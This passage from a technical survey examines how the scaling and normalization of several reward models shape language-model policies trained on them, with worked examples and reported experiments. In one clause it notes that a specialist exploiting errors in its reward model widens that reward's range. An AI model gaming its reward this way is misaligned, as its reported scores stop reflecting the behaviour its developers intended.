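
Other methods make the coefficients more flexible. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) learns separate coefficients for each layer of the network and adjusts them to the context. *MAPES* (2026) derives them from signals about which parameter changes improve each objective, whereas many earlier methods relied on the size of the changes. Better coefficients can bring the combined model closer to the Pareto front, but they don't determine how much of one reward is worth a given amount of another.

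### The ranges behind λ

Suppose a user gives r₁ a weight of 1 − μ and r₂ a weight of μ. Rame and colleagues' mathematics shows that the obvious choice, λ = μ, is best only if the rewards have equal ranges.

They assume that each reward is quadratic, so that it falls with the square of the distance from its own specialist, though it may fall faster in some directions than in others. Let Δ₁ = r₁(θ₁) − r₁(θ₂) be what r₁ loses in moving from its own specialist to the other one, and let Δ₂ = r₂(θ₂) − r₂(θ₁) be the corresponding loss for r₂. At a given λ, r₁ is λ²Δ₁ below its maximum and r₂ is (1 − λ)²Δ₂ below its own. The weighted loss is therefore

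(1 − μ) · λ²Δ₁ + μ · (1 − λ)²Δ₂,

and it is smallest at

λ = μΔ₂ / ((1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂).

If both weights are positive, this equals μ only when Δ₁ = Δ₂. A developer could make them equal by dividing each reward by its Δ. Setting λ = μ is therefore range normalization, which scales each reward to be 0 at the other reward's specialist and 1 at its own.

For example, with Δ₁ = 1, Δ₂ = 4 and μ = 0.5, the formula gives λ = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

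| λ | Loss on r₁ | Loss on r₂ | Average loss, raw units | Average loss, share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 34% |

A developer who trusts the raw units should choose λ = 0.8, and one who considers them arbitrary should choose λ = 0.5. In raw units, λ = 0.5 is the best choice for someone who weights r₁ at 0.8 and r₂ at 0.2.

If the specialists are optimal for their rewards, they are the two ends of the Pareto front, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the frontier ranges that Gonczarowski and Segev use. Terrible answers that neither specialist gives don't affect these ranges. But the ranges depend on how well each specialist was trained, and a specialist that exploits errors in its reward model widens that reward's range. The link to ranges also holds only for two rewards. With three or more, under the simpler assumption that each reward falls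 equally fast in all directions, the best coefficients are proportional to μᵢ times the rate at which reward i falls with squared distance. Setting λ = μ then equalizes these rates, but the ranges can still differ.

Xie and colleagues criticize rewarded soups with an example in which the shortfall comes mainly from a difference in scale between the rewards. The example has two quadratic rewards with equal weights. Averaging the specialists with λ = 0.5 gives a weighted reward of −3.50, while the best possible is −2.60. The ranges are Δ₁ = 8 and Δ₂ = 20, so the formula gives λ = 0.71, which raises the weighted reward to −2.86. Correcting for the ranges removes about 70% of the shortfall without any retraining.

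The rest of the shortfall arises because the same λ applies to every parameter, although the best compromise differs from one parameter to another. Rame and colleagues prove that, with equal ranges and equal weights, this loss is at most 3% of the range if neither reward falls more than twice as fast as the other in any direction, and at most 17% if one can fall up to ten times as fast.

Their experiments do support λ = μ as a nearly optimal choice, but they tested it with normalized rewards. They trained captioning models on two measures of overlap with human captions and rescaled each measure so that the initial model scored 1 and the worst model 0, so the result doesn't show that λ = μ works for rewards with very different scales.

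### How the KL penalty brings back the raw scale

In the quadratic analysis, multiplying r₁ by 10 doesn't move its maximum, so the specialists and their averages stay the same. With a KL penalty, scale matters because training trades reward against divergence from the reference policy, so a reward with a wider scale moves its specialist further from that policy. Rame and colleagues used a KL penalty for their language models, with a coefficient of 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for other tasks.

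Suppose a prompt has two answers, y and y′, which the reference policy gives equally often. r₁ favors y by 1 point, r₂ favors y′ by 1 point, and β = 1. The exact solution from the first section gives the specialists log-odds of 1 and −1 in favor of y. Averaging these gives log-odds of 0, so each answer has a probability of 50%. If we first multiply r₁ by 10, its specialist's log-odds become 10, the average becomes 4.5, and y gets a probability of 99%.

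Training on the raw sum with weights of 0.5 would have given exactly the same policy. This is true in general. If the weights add up to 1 and πᵢ is the exact solution for reward rᵢ, then

π₁(y | x)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y | x)^wₙ is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp((w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)) / β).

Averaging the log-probabilities of specialists is therefore the same as adding their raw rewards. This is why MPO, described in the previous section, can use trained policies in place of reward models, but it also means the rewards keep their raw scales.

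Averaging parameters only approximates averaging log-probabilities. Rame and colleagues prove that it gives nearly the same result as averaging the networks' outputs if the specialists are close together. Xie and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They also tested MOD, which combines the specialists' predictions for each next token. Its fronts covered areas of 1.08, 1.09 and 0.62 on the first three trade-offs in the table above, almost the same as those for rewarded soups.

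The effect of setting λ = μ therefore depends on how the specialists were trained. With a strong KL penalty, which keeps the specialists close together, it approximates a weighted sum of raw scores. With no penalty and fully trained specialists, it is closer to range normalization. A developer can at least measure Δ₁ and Δ₂ by scoring both specialists' answers with both reward models.

A single user can avoid the problem by trying different values of λ and keeping the answers they like best. This requires no common scale, because the user compares the answers directly. This method can't resolve disagreements within a group about which value to use.

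### Voting over policies

Alamdari and colleagues keep everyone's rewards separate and let people vote on policies. They define a person's rank for a policy π as

Fᵢ(π) = the share of all possible policies whose average reward for person i is no higher than π's.

An affine transformation of a person's reward doesn't change the order of the policies, so it doesn't change F. In the two-answer example, a policy is the probability p of giving y. A person who prefers y ranks the policy at p, and a person who prefers y′ ranks it at 1 − p, whether they score the two answers 1 point apart or 10.

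Ranking policies instead of answers avoids the lottery objection. In the six-answer example, both reward models rank the lottery between P and Q at least as high as R, so a rule that selects only Pareto-optimal policies can't choose R.

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to these ranks:

- The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks.
- Under 90% approval, each person approves every policy that they rank above at least 90% of the others, and the policy with the most approvals wins.
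- The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest rank is as high as possible.
- The proportional veto core lets any share of the people reject an equal share of the policies. For example, it excludes a policy if 60% of the people all prefer the same 40% of policies to it.

There is provably always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. The average of all possible policies meets this bound, even though it ignores what people want, and the max-quantile rule can often do better.

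They tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time, and each person cares about only some of them. To imitate arbitrary units, they multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. The table shows how equally the rules treated people, with everyone's rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A lower Gini index means more equality, and a higher geometric mean is better.

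| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest raw minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The voting rules did much better than the rules that use raw rewards. But Alamdari and colleagues didn't include relative utilitarianism, which would also have removed the random factors. The experiment therefore shows that arbitrary units do harm, not that voting is better than range normalization.

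Voting over policies is also hard to compute. The simulation had only 243 states and 6 actions, and Alamdari and colleagues estimated people's ranks from 500,000 random policies. They say that scaling beyond thousands of people, states or actions will require better algorithms. They also prove that finding the winner under some approval rules is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in all cases.

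For language models, the ranks become uninformative because nearly every sensible policy would get a rank close to 1 from everyone. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers and we draw policies uniformly from all probability distributions over them. Each policy mixes so many answers that the policies' average rewards have a standard deviation only about 3% as large as that of the individual answers' rewards. A policy whose average reward is just a tenth of the answers' standard deviation above their mean therefore already ranks above about 99.9% of all policies.

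Unless a few answers dominate, the rank of a policy near the middle also depends almost entirely on the z-score of its average reward, measured on the 1,000 answers. Maximizing the lowest rank then amounts to maximizing the lowest z-score. A developer could instead rank policies within a smaller set, such as trained models, but would have to choose which ones to include.

### The Nash product and its zero point

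The Nash product comes from the theory of bargaining. It picks the policy that maximizes

(J₁(π) − d₁) · (J₂(π) − d₂) · … · (Jₙ(π) − dₙ),

where Jᵢ(π) is the policy's average reward for group i, and dᵢ is what the group would get if no agreement were reached. Economists call the dᵢ the disagreement point. Multiplying a group's reward by 10 multiplies the product by 10 for every policy, so the winner stays the same. As *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) recounts, Nash showed that this is the only solution that satisfies four axioms: Pareto efficiency, symmetry, independence of scale, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which relative utilitarianism violates.

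In the six-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives all six answers equally often. It then averages 4.67 on A and 7.67 on B, which the developer can use as the zero points. The best policies mix P and Q. If q is the probability of Q, the product is

(5.33 − 8q) · (14q − 1.67),

which is highest at q = 0.39. Frontier ranges left P and Q tied, whereas the Nash product selects a particular mixture, with gains of 2.19 on A and 3.83 on B. Doubling A's scores or adding 10 to them makes no difference, because the zero point changes in the same way.

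The gains also determine an exchange rate between the rewards. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so a small improvement in a reward has a weight inversely proportional to that reward's gain so far. Here one point on A counts 3.83 / 2.19 = 1.75 times as much as one point on B, which is the factor at which P and Q tie. During training, a developer could use a weighted sum and update the weights as the gains change. Combining the gradients of separate rewards takes more compute. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that one such method must compute a separate gradient for every objective.

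According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the zero point is a choice that designers usually leave implicit. If the reference policy also gives the terrible answer V as often as the others, its averages fall to 2.57 on A and 6.57 on B, and the share of Q rises from 39% to 48%. A's supporters lose influence because their fallback is worse. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) presents a method for training on several losses at once that takes the zero points from a competitive equilibrium between the objectives.

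In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) apply the Nash product to reward models learned from several groups' comparisons. They add the same constant C₀ to every group's scores, large enough to keep all scores positive, and use zero as the disagreement point. They point out that different values of C₀ can lead to different policies, yet the comparison labels can't determine its value.

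Adding a large constant to the scores can even undo the Nash product's independence of scale. If we add 100 to the scores of both A and B in the six-answer example, the Nash product always picks Q, just as the raw sum does. If we double A's scores before adding 100, it always picks P. This happens because log(C₀ + r) is nearly linear in r when r is small compared with C₀, so maximizing the product is nearly the same as maximizing the raw sum. A developer who wants independence of scale therefore has to measure the zero point in each reward's own units, for example as the reference policy's average.

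That choice has a drawback when the rewards are fully opposed. If one group prefers y, the other prefers y′, and these are the only two answers, any change from the reference policy makes one group worse off. The highest possible product is then zero, and the policy does not move from the reference policy.

Setting each group's zero at its worst answer avoids this, but then the strength of preferences has no effect. In the previous section's example, 70% of people favor y by 1 point and 30% favor y′ by 10. If the developer raises each group's gain to the power of its share of the population, the policy that maximizes the Nash product gives y 70% of the time, and would even if the minority's gap were 1,000 points. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) favors the Nash product but acknowledges that in many one-off decisions the product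 ignores such differences and allocates resources at random.

The Nash product still depends on the shape of each reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of two people dividing a pie. One person's utility is their share x, and the other's is the square root of the remaining share. The product x · √(1 − x) is highest at x = 2/3, so the second person, whose utility flattens as their share grows, gets only a third. Similarly, a group whose reward model compresses the differences between good answers would get less of what it wants.

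Zhong and colleagues also describe a method that uses no scores. For every pair of answers, they take the share of a group's labels that favor the first answer minus the share that favor the second, and average these margins over the groups. They look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, called a von Neumann winner, which exists even when preferences are cyclic. Every margin lies between −1 and 1, so no group can dominate by having very wide score gaps, but a group with more consistent labels still has more influence. If one group's labels favor y by 73% to 27%, its margin is 0.46, while a group that unanimously favors y′ has a margin of −1, so y′ wins if the groups count equally.

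## How much the choice of normalization changes the trained policy

When a developer adds scores, a normalization with fixed statistics affects the policy in a simple way. Let sᵢ be the number by which the developer divides reward i, which is its range under min-max normalization and its standard deviation under z-scores. The exact solution from the first section then becomes

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp((w₁r₁(x, y)/s₁ + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)/sₙ) / β).

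Subtracting the minimum or mean from each reward does not change the trained policy, and dividing reward i by sᵢ is equivalent to changing its weight from wᵢ to wᵢ/sᵢ. Dividing all rewards by the same number is equivalent to multiplying β by that number.

In the six-answer example, min-max normalization is equivalent to weighting the raw rewards from A and B 2 to 1, and z-scores to weighting them 1.59 to 1. P overtakes Q at 1.75 to 1, so the top answer differs between the two methods. With a KL penalty, the policy spreads its probability over several answers, and the choice of normalization changes how much each one gets. The table shows the exact solutions for weights of 0.5 each and equal starting probabilities.

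| Normalization | β | P | Q | R | S | Average A | Average B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.10 | 40% | 24% | 24% | 11% | 7.2 | 10.0 | 0.47 |
| Z-scores | 0.10 | 24% | 67% | 9% | 1% | 4.5 | 15.5 | 0.92 |
| Z-scores | 0.32 | 28% | 39% | 21% | 11% | 6.1 | 12.0 | 0.47 |

With the same β, switching to z-scores raises the average of B from 10.0 to 15.5. But the policy also moves about twice as far from the reference policy, because standard deviations are smaller than ranges, so dividing by them gives larger scores. If the developer raises β until the KL divergence is the same as before, B's average rises only to 12.0. Most of the increase at the original β therefore came from a weaker KL penalty relative to the scores. An experiment that compares two normalizations at the same β mixes the effect of this weaker penalty with the effect of the normalization itself.

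### The same front, a different point on it

Min-max normalization and z-scores produce exactly the same set of policies across all weights and all values of β, but each policy requires different weights and a different β under the two methods. They therefore trace the same Pareto front, though a given pair of weights leads to different points on it.

So the choice of normalization matters to a user who enters "70% harmless, 30% helpful" and gets whatever policy those weights produce, but not to a developer who trains many policies and picks one by looking at its answers. To measure the effect on the user, an experiment has to compare policies at fixed weights, because comparing Pareto fronts only covers the developer's case.

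With two rewards, the size of the shift is easy to calculate. If one method stretches the first reward k times as much relative to the second as another method does, a weight of w under the first method corresponds under the other to

k · w / (k · w + 1 − w).

In the six-answer example, k is 2 / 1.59 = 1.26, so equal weights under min-max normalization correspond to 0.56 and 0.44 under z-scores. For a checklist that half of the answers pass and a normally distributed reward measured on 100 answers, k is 2.5, and equal weights correspond to 0.71 and 0.29. Without normalization, the imbalance can be far larger. Two of the open reward models in the first section had margins that differed by a factor of more than twenty, so equal weights on their raw scores act like weights of at least 0.95 and at most 0.05. In these examples, whether the developer normalizes matters more than which of the two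 methods they use.

### A theorem on undetermined scales

Other kinds of labels leave a different scale undetermined. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, July 2026) includes a theorem for the setting where an expert compares whole behaviors on several objectives at once. The expert can prefer either behavior, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because the objectives conflict. A learning algorithm has to recover one reward per objective from these labels alone.

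The model extends Bradley-Terry. The sum of the reward differences determines which behavior the expert tends to prefer. The label "incomparable" becomes more probable as the standard deviation of those differences, multiplied by a sensitivity γ, increases. Doubling the standard deviation and halving γ leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so the labels determine the sum of the rewards but not how far apart the individual rewards are.

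For two rewards, let m be their average and h half their difference, so that r₁ = m + h and r₂ = m − h. The algorithm recovers m + c · h and m − c · h, with an unknown positive c, and cannot tell which reward belongs to which objective. If it has labeled them correctly, a user who gives the first reward a weight of w gets the policy for the sum

w(m + c · h) + (1 − w)(m − c · h) = m + c(2w − 1)h.

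The true rewards would give the same result with a weight of 1/2 + c(w − 1/2). The table compares this shift with the one caused by scale differences between separate reward models.

| Weight the user requests for r₁ | Effective weight if r₁'s scale is twice as wide | Effective weight if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
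| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

When separate reward models differ in scale, the intermediate weights shift but the extremes don't. The undetermined c instead shifts the extremes and never affects equal weights. If c is below 1, users can't reach the ends of the Pareto front. If c is 2, a requested weight of 0.9 becomes 1.3 for the first reward and −0.3 for the second, so training works against the second objective. Drago and colleagues avoid such negative weights by fixing γ at a value at least as high as the true one, which keeps c at or below 1.

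With two rewards and c at most 1, every policy obtained this way with positive weights is still Pareto-optimal for the true rewards. With three rewards, the labels also leave a rotation undetermined, so a weight meant for one objective can partly apply to another. Drago and colleagues prove that the policies remain Pareto-optimal if the weights lie within a distance of 0.41 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The guarantee is weaker for a user who cares about only one objective, since another policy might be better on all three rewards by up to a quarter of the largest reward range.

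### Normalizations that no fixed weights can imitate

Quantiles are not a change of weights, which is why R can win under them in the six-answer example.

Another exception occurs when the developer recomputes the statistics for each group of answers, because the effective weight wᵢ/sᵢ then differs from prompt to prompt. Even within one group, the z-score is not proportional to the raw score, because each answer affects the standard deviation. If three of four answers score 0, the fourth gets a z-score of 1.73 whether it scores 1 or 100.

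A common factor also affects the trained policy when it varies between prompts. CorrGRPO, which divides the total reward by a number based on the rewards' correlations, never changes the trade-off within a prompt, but it produced different policies from GRPO. In Hu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, it raised the average share of exactly correct calls from 58.3% to 61.0% with one model and from 59.6% to 62.2% with another. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, more of its programs passed all tests, but the share that ran without errors fell from 85.5% to 80.7%.

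Whether such a factor helps depends on the noise in the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus noise. On prompts where the answers are about equally good, most of the spread in scores is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies that noise. Omitting the division improved the quality and diversity of answers when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. In the tool-calling experiment with GDPO described earlier, omitting it kept the model from learning the required format at all.

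When a rule combines scores in some way other than adding them, even adding a constant to one model's scores can change which answer wins. Suppose a developer picks the answer whose lower score is highest. With the raw scores of the six answers, R wins with a lower score of 8. If we add 20 to all of A's scores, B's score is the lower one for every answer, so Q wins. If we add 20 to B's scores instead, P wins. *MPO* gives this as the reason to normalize before max-min training, since a reward that is lower than all the others for every answer would largely determine the policy by itself.

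### The ablations of October 2026

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares min-max normalization with a substitute while holding the rest of the method fixed. The method, MAESTRO, trains a single policy that takes the user's weights in its prompt. During training, it shifts the distribution from which it draws weights toward those for which the policy currently does worst.

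To find those weights, MAESTRO has to put the rewards on a common scale. It samples eight answers and gives each one, for each reward, the average of

σ(τ · (r − r′))

over the scores r′ of the other seven. If τ is very large, this is the share of the other answers that the answer beats, which is a rank. If τ is small, it is close to a straight-line function of the raw score. Lee and colleagues used τ = 1.

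The first ablation replaced this formula with min-max normalization. Training used prompts from BeaverTails, a data set about harmful requests, with one pair of rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness and another for humor and helpfulness. Averaged over five random seeds, the fronts from the two normalizations were close for both pairs. The second ablation set τ to 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, added a summarization task, and evaluated each policy at the same 11 pairs of weights. The fronts again differed little. For harmlessness and helpfulness, moderate values of τ spaced the policies somewhat more evenly along the front than the largest value did.

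In these ablations, normalization only affected which weights MAESTRO trained on, and the policy always learned from the weighted sum of raw rewards. The results therefore don't show what happens when a developer normalizes the rewards the policy learns from. The sweep over τ also never rescaled one reward relative to another, because multiplying τ by ten has the same effect on the formula as multiplying every reward by ten.

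Lee and colleagues also judged these ablations by plotted fronts, which can hide differences at fixed weights. In their main results on the summarization task, for example, they measured both the area that each method's front covers and the average weighted reward that users would get at the weights they request. Panacea, an earlier method, had the smallest area of the five methods (0.79, against 1.48 for MAESTRO) but the highest weighted reward (0.67, against 0.60 for MAESTRO).

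Other choices had clearer effects than the normalization formula. When Lee and colleagues divided β by the number of rewards, the Pareto fronts improved. They reasoned that a single policy for all users sees each reward with an average weight of only 1/n, so the usual β constrains it more than it constrains a specialist policy. The same runs allowed a larger KL divergence, which may account for part of the gain. By contrast, scaling the rewards to roughly 0 to 1 did not fix their reimplementation of MO-ODPO, whose policies stayed almost the same whatever weights the prompt contained. They suspect their model was harder to steer than the larger one in the original experiments.

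How far a change in weights can move a policy also depends on how much the rewards conflict. Lee and colleagues found that reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on which of two answers was better 26% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, and the Pareto fronts were long. One pair of summarization reward models agreed 44% of the time. For these rewards, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at all weights, and even training separately for each pair of weights produced only slightly different policies. A developer with rewards like these has little reason to worry about the normalization.

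### Changing the weight of a length reward

Rescaling a reward amounts to reweighting it, so experiments with different weights indicate how much an error in the scale would matter. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems, using both GRPO and GDPO, with one reward for correctness and another for keeping the answer within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and set the length weight to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

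Lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect. On AIME, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently produce more long answers. The share clearly rose only at 0.25, on AIME for both methods and on the easier MATH benchmark for GDPO. In this experiment, misjudging the scale of the length reward would have mattered at a factor of four but hardly at a factor of two.

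For GRPO, part of the explanation is that its normalization can cancel the weight. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) works through a case in which every answer in a group is correct and a length penalty with weight α spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation α/√12, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 = 1.73,

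whatever α is. In that paper's experiments, dividing by the standard deviation quickly reduced both the length of the answers and their accuracy, so the method leaves the division out.

GDPO applies the weights after computing the z-scores, so this cancellation doesn't occur within a group. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward. When they trained a smaller model with equal weights, it reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness dropped. If all answers to a prompt are correct, nothing counters the pressure toward shorter ones, and halving that pressure probably produces the same result slightly later.

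Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, found a similar insensitivity with three rewards, for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three sets of fixed weights:

| Weights for accuracy, brevity, clarity | Accuracy, GRPO | Tokens, GRPO | Accuracy, REINFORCE | Tokens, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
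| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2% | 701 | 78.9% | 837 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 83.2% | 687 | 79.8% | 872 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% | 650 | 77.8% | 676 |

The weight of accuracy relative to brevity falls by a factor of three from the first row to the last. With GRPO, accuracy stayed within half a point and the answers became 7% shorter. With REINFORCE, an older training algorithm, the answers became 19% shorter. Each figure is an average over all the Pareto-optimal checkpoints of a training run, so the final policies may have differed more.

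### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward itself, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Under the original rewards with equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both scored 1. Under the new rule, a short wrong answer scored 0, a long correct answer scored 1, and a short correct answer scored 2.

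| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | AMC accuracy | AMC over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% |
| GRPO, original length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% |
| GDPO, original length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% |

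The condition relaxed the length limit more than any of the lower weights had. With GDPO, accuracy rose on three of five benchmarks, stayed the same on one and fell by 0.4 points on the other. With GRPO, it rose only on AIME and fell on three. Lowering the weight of the conditional reward from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers under both methods, as intended.

Lowering the original weight to 0.75 had already put long correct answers ahead of short wrong ones, by 1 to 0.75, but changed little. With the original reward, a wrong answer could still earn something by being short. On a problem the model can't solve, that reward teaches it to give up quickly at any positive weight, and no normalization of the length reward removes that incentive.

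The training logs in *What Broke & Why* support the same conclusion. Four attempts to normalize each reward separately did not beat a version that gave the secondary rewards only for correct answers. But one of the four crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are not a controlled comparison.

### Experiments that vary only the normalization

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 combine several rewards and vary only the normalization. None of the experiments below compares min-max normalization with z-scores at the same weights and KL divergence, which would be necessary to measure the shift calculated at the start of this section.

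The largest effects appear when one reward is not normalized. *FLOORA* (2026) trained a small model for architectural design on a reward model with unbounded scores and automatic checks that score between 0 and 1. Without normalization, the reward model's score rose to 28.7 on average over three runs, but geometric correctness reached only 0.38, much lower than with moderate normalization.

In *CRoS* (2026), the normalization determined whether a second reward raised or lowered accuracy. The method combines a reward for correct answers with a score based on how scrambling the model's written reasoning changes the probability of its answer. Average accuracy was 38.0% when training on correctness alone, 34.5% when the raw score was added with a weight of 1, and 39.8% when the score's rank within the group was added with the same weight. A smaller weight might also have kept the raw score from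 lowering accuracy, but a fixed weight could not have corrected for a scale that varies between questions.

Even a small change in how one estimates the top of a range can affect the trained policy. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which calls its normalization a "load-bearing design choice", trained models to write programs that solve optimization problems. The control estimated the largest possible bonus from favorable combinations of items by multiplying the average bonus by the number of possible pairs. The variant added up the largest bonuses instead. With the same weights, data and training budget, the share of valid solutions fell from 97.8% with the control to 70.4% with the variant. The size of the drop is uncertain because the variant's three runs had a standard deviation of 24 points.

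Replacing one reasonable normalization with another has had smaller and less consistent effects. Bai and colleagues replaced only GDPO's z-scores, using their form of quantiles instead. Six of seven benchmark scores rose, including instruction following from 78.6 to 81.7 and creative writing from 24.0 to 27.5, but the score on difficult prompts fell from 14.0 to 12.3. When they also made the rewards uncorrelated, the creative writing score dropped to 21.5, below the 24.0 with z-scores alone. These swings suggest that differences of two or three points on these benchmarks may not be due to the normalization.

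The gap was even smaller with a single reward, where normalization cannot shift a trade-off between rewards. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) compared ranks with min-max normalization within each group. Average accuracy on mathematics problems was 69.8% with ranks and 69.0% with min-max normalization.

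## Measuring the scale on one prompt or across all prompts

A developer who wants two groups to have equal influence has to decide whether it should be equal on every prompt or only on average. Normalizing rewards with statistics from each prompt's answers makes it equal on every prompt. If the statistics are pooled over many prompts, a group can have more influence on some prompts and less on others.

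### Two people and two prompts

Suppose two people have scored two answers, a and b, to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Person 1, answer a | Person 1, answer b | Person 2, answer a | Person 2, answer b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the developer measures one min-max scale per person over both prompts, both people's raw scores run from 0 to 10. On prompt X, a gets 1 + 0 = 1 and b gets 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, so a wins. On prompt Y, b wins by the same margin, so each person's preferred response wins on the prompt that matters more to them.

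With a separate scale for each prompt, response a gets 1 from person 1 and 0 from person 2 on both prompts, and response b gets the reverse, which makes both prompts ties. Z-scores also cancel out, so every advantage is zero and training leaves the policy unchanged.

The ties leave both people worse off. If the policy gives both answers equally often, person 1 gets an average of 5 points on X and 0.5 on Y, or 5.5 in total, and person 2's total is also 5.5. With one scale per person, each gets 10. This comparison assumes only that a gap of 10 on one prompt means more to a person than a gap of 1 on another, so it doesn't require a common unit for the two people.

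### One decision or all possible decisions

MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same choice for moral theories. A "Narrow" account normalizes each theory's scores over the options in the decision at hand, and a "Broad" account normalizes them over all conceivable options. They tentatively favor Narrow, whereas Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favored Broad in an earlier paper.

Their main practical reason is that nobody can apply a Broad account, because that would require knowing the variance of a theory's scores over every conceivable option. A Narrow account needs only the options in a single decision, which are at least roughly known. They also argue that Narrow accounts work better for theories under which some options can't be compared at all.

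The practical reason is weaker for reward models, because a developer can sample answers to thousands of training prompts. But the mix of prompts then affects the scale. Adding many requests for help with weapons would probably widen the spread of harmlessness scores, which would lower the weight of harmlessness on every other prompt.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that a Narrow account can't represent some decisions as having higher stakes for one theory than for another. It also compares theories inconsistently, since the gap between the same two options can be equal for two theories in one decision and unequal in the next. MacAskill and colleagues again reply that incomparable theories have no true relative stakes, so a Narrow account can't misrepresent them.

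That reply doesn't address the loss in the two-person example. Person 1's gap is ten times as wide on X as on Y, and this comparison uses only person 1's scores. A Narrow account discards it, so both people do worse by their own scores.

Another objection is that Narrow accounts violate Contraction Consistency, the principle that removing an option nobody would have chosen should not change the choice. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, a manager is choosing between three applicants. He has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. The Borda count picks C. If A withdraws, it picks B over C by 60% to 40%, although the manager would not have hired A. Variance voting over a single decision has the same problem.

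They aren't sure how serious this objection is, and accept that it could reasonably lead someone to prefer a Broad account. Violating Contraction Consistency also encourages tactical voting, so the objection matters more when reward models represent groups of people.

### Scores without a common zero

The strongest reason to use per-prompt statistics is that Bradley-Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt, so any constant can be added to all the scores for a prompt without changing the fit. If we add 100 to both of person 1's scores on X, they become 110 and 100, which fit person 1's choices equally well. But person 1's pooled range grows from 10 to 110, and the lead of a over b on X shrinks to 10/110 = 0.09. Person 2's lead of 0.1 for b is now larger, so b wins both prompts.

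Pooled z-scores have the same problem. The constant raises person 1's standard deviation from 4.2 to 52.4, and b again wins both prompts. Computing the statistics separately for X avoids this, because the constant shifts the minimum, maximum and mean by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

The gaps may not be comparable across prompts either. A gap can be wide because the answers were easy to tell apart, even if the prompt mattered no more than others. For a related reason, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest grouping response times by text complexity or labeling session, as well as by person. Dividing by each prompt's spread removes differences in how consistently prompts were labeled, but also real differences in how much they matter.

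A developer can also draw the reference sample from a group of similar prompts, for example by pooling medical questions separately from requests for poems. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots and group the data by the weights a user requests, taking the minimum and maximum of each reward over recorded behaviors with similar weights. When a user cares mostly about speed, the top of the energy-saving scale is the best result among similarly fast behaviors, so the robot doesn't have to match the most economical behavior in the whole data set.

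### Subtracting each prompt's mean and dividing by a pooled spread

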